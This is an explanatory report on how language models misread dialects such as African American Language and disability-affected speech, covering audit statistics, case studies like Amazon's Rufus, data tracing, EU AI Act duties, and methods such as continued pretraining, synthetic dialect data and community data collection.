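Suppose a model gets 7% of items right only in the standard form, 4% right only in the dialect, and the rest either right in both or wrong in both. The dialect gap is then 3 points, about the size of GPT-5.5's gap on Yang's reasoning problems.

Only the items with different results in the two forms reveal anything about the gap. If dialect made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour either form, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance:

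McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items the model answers correctly only in the standard form, and c is the number it answers correctly only in the dialect. If dialect made no difference, a statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The table applies the same percentages to two tests of different sizes. The p-value is the probability of a split between b and c at least this uneven if dialect made no difference.

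| Items | b | c | Statistic | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 84 | 48 | 9.8 | 0.002 | 1.1 to 4.9 points |
| 300 | 21 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.12 | −0.7 to 6.7 points |

The gap is 3 points in both tests, but only the larger test gives good evidence that the gap is real. With 300 items, an auditor would miss a true gap of this size about two times in three. The auditor would need about 960 items to detect it four times in five.

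A small community may not have enough writers to produce 960 pairs, so an audit will often find no significant gap even when there is one. A developer could wrongly take that as proof that the model serves the community well. Publishing the confidence interval makes this mistake less likely because it shows how large the gap could be, which is nearly 7 points in the smaller test.

A small test can still detect a large failure if it focuses on forms that community members expect the model to misread. Suppose a test has 40 pairs built around stressed BEEN, and the model gets only the standard version right in 12 pairs and only the dialect version right in two. The exact version of McNemar's test, which is more reliable for such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.013. This would be good evidence that the model has a problem with stressed BEEN, but it wouldn't measure the model's overall accuracy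 in AAL.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent, and ten rewordings of one question are not. An auditor who tests many dialects also has to allow for chance findings, because testing 20 dialects with no real gap would produce one false alarm on average at the 5% significance level.

### Run the tests at each training stage

A base model may not answer a direct question, but an auditor can compare the probabilities it gives to two continuations. The prompt could be a short exchange in which someone asks whether a woman is married and is told "She BEEN married", followed by "So right now she is". The auditor checks whether "married" or "single" gets the higher probability, and repeats the test in mainstream English to see whether the model can do the task at all.

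To test a reward model, the auditor can write two replies to the same AAL message, one based on each reading of it, and see which reply scores higher. Yang's test did not include this comparison.

If the base model gives the wrong reading a higher probability than the right one, the problem began before fine-tuning. If only the assistant misreads the text, fine-tuning is the likely cause. Auditors can make this comparison with open model families like those Kou and colleagues used.

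Outsiders can test most commercial products only as finished systems. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, this way. They converted Amazon's published example questions into five dialects with Multi-VALUE and typed 720 versions into the app by hand. They counted the wrong answers and the requests for clarification.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in AAL, Indian English and Singaporean English than to the original versions in mainstream English. When a question about a product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When the same kind of question left out "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?", it failed 69% of the time (25 of 36), searching for other products instead of answering.

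The prompts were variations on a much smaller set of questions, so 69% is a rough figure, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The audit can't show the cause. The language model may have misread the sentence, or another part of the product may have treated it as a search. Amazon could find out by testing the parts separately.

The researchers also built a copy of Rufus to test more prompts automatically, by giving GPT-4o mini a set of instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The copy and the original agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty. This is weak evidence that the copy is accurate, because two chatbots that seldom express uncertainty will agree most of the time anyway. Anyone using a copy should check its important findings on the real product.

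### Have members judge the answers

An answer can sound helpful even when it is based on a misreading, so the judges need to know what the writer meant. The writer should explain this before seeing any answers. Other members can then compare each answer with the explanation.

Specific questions work better than general impressions. Deas and colleagues' judges agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text, but hardly at all on whether it was stereotyped. For stressed BEEN, the auditor could ask judges whether the answer treats the woman as still married. At least two people should judge each answer, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed.

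Another language model could judge far more answers than community members can, but it might misread the same things as the model being tested. An auditor who uses one should first compare its judgments with those of community members on a sample of answers.

### Trace failures back to data

For a few open models, software can match an answer to the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that does this for the OLMo models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the answer into tokens, finds the longest run of text starting at each word that also occurs in the corpus, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

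Matching words don't necessarily show where an idea came from. When Ruckdeschel and colleagues traced a sentence OLMo 2 had written about the symptoms of vicarious trauma, the matches included a passage about nicotine and caffeine that happened to contain the same words about symptoms. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral judgments, found that 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision.

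Omission makes tracing even harder because there is no text to match. The auditor has to search for text that could have taught the right reading and compare it with text that supports the wrong one. Li and colleagues did something similar when they traced foods and clothes to particular cultures. If the corpus contains thousands of sentences like "she's been married" and almost none with stressed BEEN, scarcity is a plausible cause of the misreading. The auditor can confirm this only by adding the missing text and retraining the model.

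### Two ways a score can mislead

Many audits of cultural coverage give a model a values survey and measure how closely its answers match those of people in different countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such scores are stable. They gave five models 180 survey questions, reversed the order of the answer options, and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text.

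Neither change should affect anyone's values, but they often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries. A model could therefore seem closer to one country than another because of how the options were listed. Telling models to answer as people from a particular country didn't solve the problem. Even with prompts that software had tuned on real survey answers, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other.

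In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of saving lives in different countries. When it had to choose, it favoured some countries over others. When the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. An auditor could reach opposite conclusions depending on which result they reported. The neutral answers don't prove that the model has no leaning, since it may have learned to give the polite answer. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own findings.

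A model's answers can also match a country's by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country were close together, near the middle of most scales. A country whose people also answer near the middle will look well represented even if the model knows nothing about it.

A low bias score can also mislead, because a group may receive one when a model has hardly encountered it. Elsafoury and Hartmann measured how strongly 23 models associated 270 marginalised groups in 25 countries with insulting or toxic language. Marginalised groups generally scored higher than dominant ones. But in Arabic models, some groups that Arabic news rarely covers, such as Ahmadi Muslims and non-binary people, had particularly low scores.

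Elsafoury and Hartmann suggest that these groups may be missing from the training text, leaving the models with no associations, good or bad. They didn't search the text for the groups, but an auditor could. An auditor could also test whether the model can correctly answer basic questions about the group. If it can't, a low bias score isn't reassuring.

Gaps in the measuring tools can also produce low scores. One of the study's tests counted offensive words in the models' sentences, using a list with 3,360 entries for English but only 1,147 for Arabic, some of which were English words. The model BLOOM scored 27% in English and 11% in standard Arabic. It may have been less offensive in Arabic, or the list may have missed offensive words.

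### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act addresses data gaps in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the Act, and work out how to address those gaps. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on and must reflect the setting in which it will operate.

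These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Misreading a dialect does not by itself make a general-purpose chatbot high-risk. A company that sold a hiring tool built on the same model would have to comply with Article 10, but it is less clear how responsible it would be for pretraining text that another company collected.

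Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

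In its template for the summary, published in July 2025, the Commission asks developers to name their main public datasets and describe the languages covered. They must also list the top 10% of the websites they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for smaller companies. An auditor could check the list for a forum where a community writes, but a small forum could be in the corpus and still fall outside the top 10%. A summary that gives the language as "English" wouldn't show whether the corpus contains any AAL.

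## What fills the gaps, and at what cost

Developers can try to fill a gap at any stage, from collecting web pages to answering a user's message. Changes to the pretraining text could help the most, but testing them properly requires pretraining a model again. Most of the measured gains therefore come from later stages.

### Changing the filters

The easiest way for developers to get more dialect text is to keep what they already collect and then discard. They could drop the word blocklist, accept pages that a program rates as only moderately likely to be in English, or add dialect writing to the examples used to train a quality filter. By Deas and colleagues' counts, dropping the blocklist alone would have raised C4's share of AAL-labelled documents by more than half.

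Loosening filters adds text, but it may not improve a model's understanding to a similar degree. Searches turned up no study that loosened a filter, trained a model on the result and tested whether it understood a dialect better. Looser filters would also let in more stereotyped text, and they can't recover conversations that nobody put online.

### Collecting speech and text with communities

Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, and Google collected 600 hours of African American Language (AAL) speech from 32 states. They held events in several cities where local Black panelists led discussions about technology, then invited people to record themselves over three weeks. The researchers found that natural AAL is scarce in existing speech data because Black users have learned to change how they talk to voice technology.

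At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, transcripts of 600 hours of speech would contain about 5.4 million words. That is very little compared with a corpus of trillions of tokens, but researchers have adapted already trained models with only a few times as much text. Recordings also preserve the stress on BEEN. The announcement gives no accuracy results.

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois records people whose disabilities affect their speech, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to its *Conduct research through the project*, about 65 organisations use its data package, which holds 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 people, including people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. In the project's first competition, entrants cut the word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong,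 from 18% to 8% (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). Better methods probably account for part of that gain.

Participants read aloud computer commands and sentences from novels, and also answer questions in their own words. Only the answers show their own phrasing, so the recordings should help a system recognize spoken words more than they help a language model interpret how a person with aphasia uses them.

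Collections in other languages have similar limits. For *WAXAL* (2026), 5,021 people described pictures in 19 African languages. One of the languages is Shona, but few people would mention *kufungisisa*, its expression for serious distress, while describing a picture. About 11,760 hours of the recordings have no transcript, so they can't go into a text corpus yet. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) reports that funding for Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, helped more than 170 new language communities join.

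Finding existing text is cheaper than commissioning it. To study how models portray disability, *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) gathered 1,249 posts from Reddit forums and used a language model to remove those by relatives, doctors and scientists. This method addresses the shortage of text written by disabled people rather than about them. But people who post on such forums are usually writing for one another, and may not want an AI developer to use their words.

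### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains a pretrained model further on new text, still by next-token prediction, and costs far less than starting again. Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) used it in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* to adapt three models to Québec French. They updated only about 1% of the parameters, and scores on Québec French improved with little loss in standard French.

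A larger study by some of the same researchers was less encouraging. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) trained nine models on 30 million tokens each, then tested them on matching Québec expressions with their meanings. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, improved most, from 27.5 to 35.7 out of 100. The two models with the best starting scores got slightly worse. The researchers trained all nine with a method that makes small updates, so fuller training might help strong models more.

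The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Doubling a mixture of formal and informal text raised CroissantLLM's score by only 0.1 points. Removing literary works from the full collection lowered the score from 33.7 to 28.3. Québec Wikipedia articles made up twice as much of the collection, but removing them had almost no effect. Training only on informal text, mostly from web forums, lowered the scores of eight of the nine models.

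Khan and colleagues suspect that the literary works, which are old enough to be out of copyright, contain more of the test's traditional expressions than modern writing does. A test of current slang might favour the forums, so the result doesn't show that novels are the best way to teach a dialect. Grammar scores hardly changed, but the grammar test asked models to spot mistakes listed in official Québec guidelines, so it couldn't show whether they had learned the dialect's own grammar.

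CroissantLLM also lost some of its ability to read standard French. After training on formal text, its score on yes-or-no comprehension questions fell from 56.2 to 37.7. With this scoring method, a model that always gave the same answer would get 37.5 if that answer were right 60% of the time, so CroissantLLM may have barely used the passages. Replacing half of a mixed dialect corpus with ordinary French raised the comprehension score from 40.8 to 50.1 and preserved the gain on Québec expressions.

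Perplexity was a poor predictor of these results. Removing the literary works gave CroissantLLM its lowest perplexity on Québec text, because the remaining text was easier to predict, but the model also got its worst score on expressions in that set of experiments.

### Adapters and synthetic dialect

Some earlier methods add small trainable layers called adapters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *TADA* (2023) trains an adapter to make a model's internal representation of a dialect sentence match that of the mainstream version, so skills learned in mainstream English should carry over. *DADA* (2023) uses one adapter for each grammatical feature and combines them as needed, which improved performance in five English dialects. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generates adapters for dialects that were not in the training data.

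Matching sentences in this way works only if the pairs are correct. Pairing "She BEEN married" with "She's been married" would teach a model the misreading. These methods also address only how well models handle dialect input, not how models write.

Synthetic conversations can cover both grammar and vocabulary. Oh and colleagues created training dialogues using the same process as for their test conversations. They took grammatical differences from the database behind Multi-VALUE and used language models with web search to find differences in vocabulary and spelling. Native speakers, many of them linguists, checked the differences and rated how common each one was. The researchers used these ratings to decide how often to apply each difference.

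A model then wrote each conversation in American English around a word that differs between varieties. The researchers had the conversation converted into another variety. Vocabulary and spelling were easy to change, but models tended to revert to mainstream grammar, so the researchers applied the grammatical rules one at a time. For the chatbot's replies, they used only the features the linguists had approved.

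Even a small error in the instructions could spoil many dialogues. In one example from earlier work, "She visited the museum yesterday" became "She has visited the museum". The example was about tense, but it also dropped "yesterday", and models that saw it learned to delete such words. Oh and colleagues worked with linguists to rewrite the faulty rules and examples.

Training on the finished dialogues helps models recognise varieties of English. On single-turn conversations, accuracy rose from about 30% to 90%, but this test was easy because the training conversations were so similar. On real text from six countries, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at choosing among nine varieties rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. The researchers had kept only passages with clear dialect markers, so accuracy on ordinary text would probably be lower.

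Training models to choose a suitable reply also made them better at naming the variety, but training them to name the variety made them 10.6 points worse at choosing a reply. Neither task tests whether a model would act correctly on a dialect word, for example by buying underwear when a British user asks for pants. The nine varieties also don't include AAL.

Small datasets may be enough when a model already has the relevant knowledge, as when Sun and colleagues used 431 examples to restore the racial meaning of "black". Teaching a model an unfamiliar meaning is likely to take more examples.

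### Understanding a dialect and writing it: DiaLLM

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) combined continued pretraining, synthetic dialect data and preference training, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B after each stage. They first trained all three models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 varieties of English from the International Corpus of English.

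The researchers then trained each model in two ways. In the broad version, the model learned from ordinary example answers and then went through preference training that covered Australian, Indian and Northern British English together. In the targeted version, both stages used a single variety, and the example answers were rewritten using Multi-VALUE's dialect rules.

They also compared three methods of preference training. DPO taught the model to prefer a dialect answer to the mainstream original. With GRPO and GSPO, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from their rewards. GRPO adjusts the model token by token, while GSPO treats each answer as a whole. Both used the same reward:

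reward = 0.8 × dialect score + 0.1 × first meaning score + 0.1 × second meaning score

For the dialect score, a classifier estimated the probability that an answer contained each of up to 135 dialect features. The score was log(1 + the sum of those probabilities). The meaning scores measured how closely the answer matched the example answer. They were included to discourage the model from adding dialect features in ways that lost the meaning.

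The table shows how the broad version affected scores on a set of standard language tasks, in mainstream English and in AAL.

| Model and language of the tasks | Original model | After dialect text | After ordinary example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, mainstream | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3, AAL | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, mainstream | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1, AAL | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
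| Gemma 3, mainstream | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 3, AAL | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Preference training then changed the AAL scores by less than two points. Painter and colleagues conclude that the two earlier stages mostly determine how well a model handles dialect, while preference training mainly changes how it writes. They call this the robustness–generation gap.

The scores don't show that the dialect text helped. After training on it, all three models did worse on the AAL tasks. Qwen3 finished more than nine points above its starting score, but only after later training on ordinary answers, and the main results include no model trained on those answers alone. The corpus is mostly formal and sorts English by country, so it wasn't well suited to teaching AAL. For the three target varieties, the tests of understanding covered only sentiment and sarcasm.

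To study the models' writing, the researchers gave 25 casual prompts to Llama. Two people familiar with each variety compared the replies and chose the more dialectal one. The table shows how often they chose the first option in each comparison, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Indian | Northern British | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect example answers, against ordinary ones | 84% | 87% | 48% |
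| GRPO for one variety, against GRPO for all three | 71% | 85% | 34% |
| Dialect example answers plus GRPO, against dialect example answers alone | 55% | 38% | 46% |

Targeted training produced recognisable Indian and Northern British English. It didn't produce recognisable Australian English, but the two Australian judges hardly agreed with each other. Adding GRPO to training on the dialect examples made no consistent difference.

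GRPO produced the highest density of the features it was rewarded for, but its replies seemed the least dialectal in a direct comparison of the three methods. The feature list includes features linguists have found in a variety, even those people don't associate with it, so a model can raise its score with features that few readers would notice.

A reply that uses more dialect isn't necessarily better. One reply, supposedly in Northern British English, described advice that aligned "with me core values", putting a casual "me" in a corporate phrase. The judges assessed how dialectal the replies were, so their choices don't show whether speakers would want to read them.

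### More representative raters

Preference training might reinforce fewer misreadings if the raters knew the dialect or had the disability. Speech data shows how much their judgments can differ from other people's. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) discusses a collection of podcast clips that annotators, apparently people who don't stutter, had labelled for stuttering. Researchers who stutter later reviewed 2,621 clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them. The original annotators had often mistaken ordinary pauses and filler words for stuttering.

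Tang and colleagues also found that people who stutter and speech therapists often perceived the same speech differently. Some participants used cues such as changes in breathing, which annotators normally ignore. A single "correct" label may hide real differences within a community, so keeping each rater's judgment would help.

Searches turned up no study that measured whether such raters produce a better chatbot. The raters also can't choose a correct answer if the model never gives one. Letting them write it themselves would avoid this problem, but it takes more of their time.

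### Help when the user asks

Developers can also use retrieval to fill gaps without changing the model. When someone enters a prompt, the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to it. The gains reported so far are small. In the Mainz study, for example, dictionary entries added three points.

Retrieval works best for unfamiliar words, such as "Schimmes", which a program can look up. Everything in "she been married" looks familiar, so the system has no obvious reason to search for the rule.

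Another option is to rewrite a message in mainstream English before the model answers it. At best, this would help as much as users switching to mainstream English themselves. But a program that can't interpret stressed BEEN would rewrite "She BEEN married" as "She's been married", and the model answering it would no longer have the original wording.

Rewriting can also remove something the speaker values. *Cripping AI* (2026) notes that captioning systems often delete stutters by default, although many people who stutter see stuttering as a way to build empathy and trust.

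A model could instead ask, "Do you mean that she is still married?" To do this at the right time, it has to recognise that its first reading may be wrong. Suppose it asks only when

probability of the other reading × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

In the earlier invented example, the model assigned the wrong reading 200 times the probability of the right one. It would then ask for clarification only if a mistake did about 200 times as much harm as a question. The gap in its training that causes the misreading also makes it overconfident.

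A developer could make the model ask clarifying questions more often when it detects dialect, but dialect speakers would then have to answer more of them than other users. An audit should therefore count clarifying questions as well as wrong answers, as Harvey and colleagues did with Amazon's chatbot.

Telling a model about the user may not help much either if the model hasn't learned what that information implies about the user's speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) gave two fine-tuned speech models either correct or incorrect clinical information about recordings of speech affected by dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. One model did equally well with both, and the other did slightly better with the correct information in only two of the conditions tested.

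### Should a chatbot speak the user's dialect?

Many AAL speakers want a chatbot to understand AAL without using it. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), Finch, Paek and colleagues had three language models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy AAL. Twelve university students who regularly used AAL rated the results. The mainstream version scored best on every measure, by especially wide margins on trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role.

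With speech, by contrast, eight evaluators preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice, and the best combination was the African American voice speaking mainstream English. These studies were small, and the evaluators all came from one university and watched or listened to conversations instead of taking part.

Poor imitation probably explains part of the dislike of written AAL. The heavy version relied on altered spellings, and evaluators said most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions described a middle-aged woman. Finch and colleagues also suggest that people are used to technology that uses mainstream English, so their preferences could change.

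A larger experiment in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) supports the main finding. In it, 498 AAL speakers answered difficult questions about short videos, with suggestions from a chatbot. They trusted the mainstream chatbot more than the one that used AAL and accepted its suggestions more often. In a parallel test, 487 speakers of queer slang had no clear preference overall, though they felt more social connection with the chatbot that used their slang.

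Bad imitation can't be the only reason some Black Americans don't want models to use African American Language (AAL). In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) gave models real examples of AAL and had them continue other people's words. Black American annotators found the results about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and didn't consider them mocking or offensive. But many of the 104 Black Americans the researchers surveyed still wanted mainstream English in formal settings. They were more open to AAL in casual settings such as text messages, and many wanted to choose for themselves.

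Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, even if not everyone wants one. A chatbot could serve both groups by understanding AAL, replying in mainstream English by default and letting the user switch. Developers should therefore test whether it understands AAL separately from how it replies.

### Who controls the data

People who favour collecting more data point out that systems trained without data from a group tend to serve that group badly. Others worry about how else the data could be used. A model that recognises dialects well could help someone infer a writer's race or region, as Painter and colleagues acknowledge. That would give employers that already scan applicants' posts another way to discriminate.

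Disability organisations have similar concerns about photographs. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have used image generators to create fictitious influencers with Down syndrome who sell sexual content. It also cites warnings that collecting more disability data can increase surveillance and reinforce narrow ideas of what disability is. But it notes that images that disabled people choose could improve how AI portrays them.

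The researchers worked with three organisations representing people with dwarfism or visual impairments, which were paid to build sets of 400 photographs. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes the same kind of arrangement and puts the time needed at three to four months. Each organisation then wrote its own licence by adapting clauses from Creative Commons, a family of standard licences. The licence could, for example, ban certain uses or require respectful portrayal. The organisations still worried about how to detect misuse and enforce the terms.

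Other projects restrict who can use the data. Howard University owns its AAL recordings and at first shares them only with researchers and institutions in the network of historically Black colleges and universities, though Google can also use them in its products. This lets the university favour work that benefits Black communities, but most other developers can't use the recordings. Such arrangements are still unusual. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on speech technology, found that community consent and shared control remain underdeveloped.

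The Speech Accessibility Project shares its recordings with users who sign an agreement. According to its *FAQ on using our data*, users must not try to identify participants, and must delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws if the project tells them to. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Privacy protections can also create gaps. The project can't currently recruit in Texas, Washington or its home state of Illinois because of their privacy laws. It also releases participants' race, age and gender only as totals. This makes individuals harder to identify, but it prevents researchers from checking whether a system works worse for, say, Black people with cerebral palsy.

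Some communities may decide that a better chatbot isn't worth the risk and keep their words out of training data altogether. This keeps those words under their control, but it doesn't remove what clinicians, journalists and imitators have already written about them.
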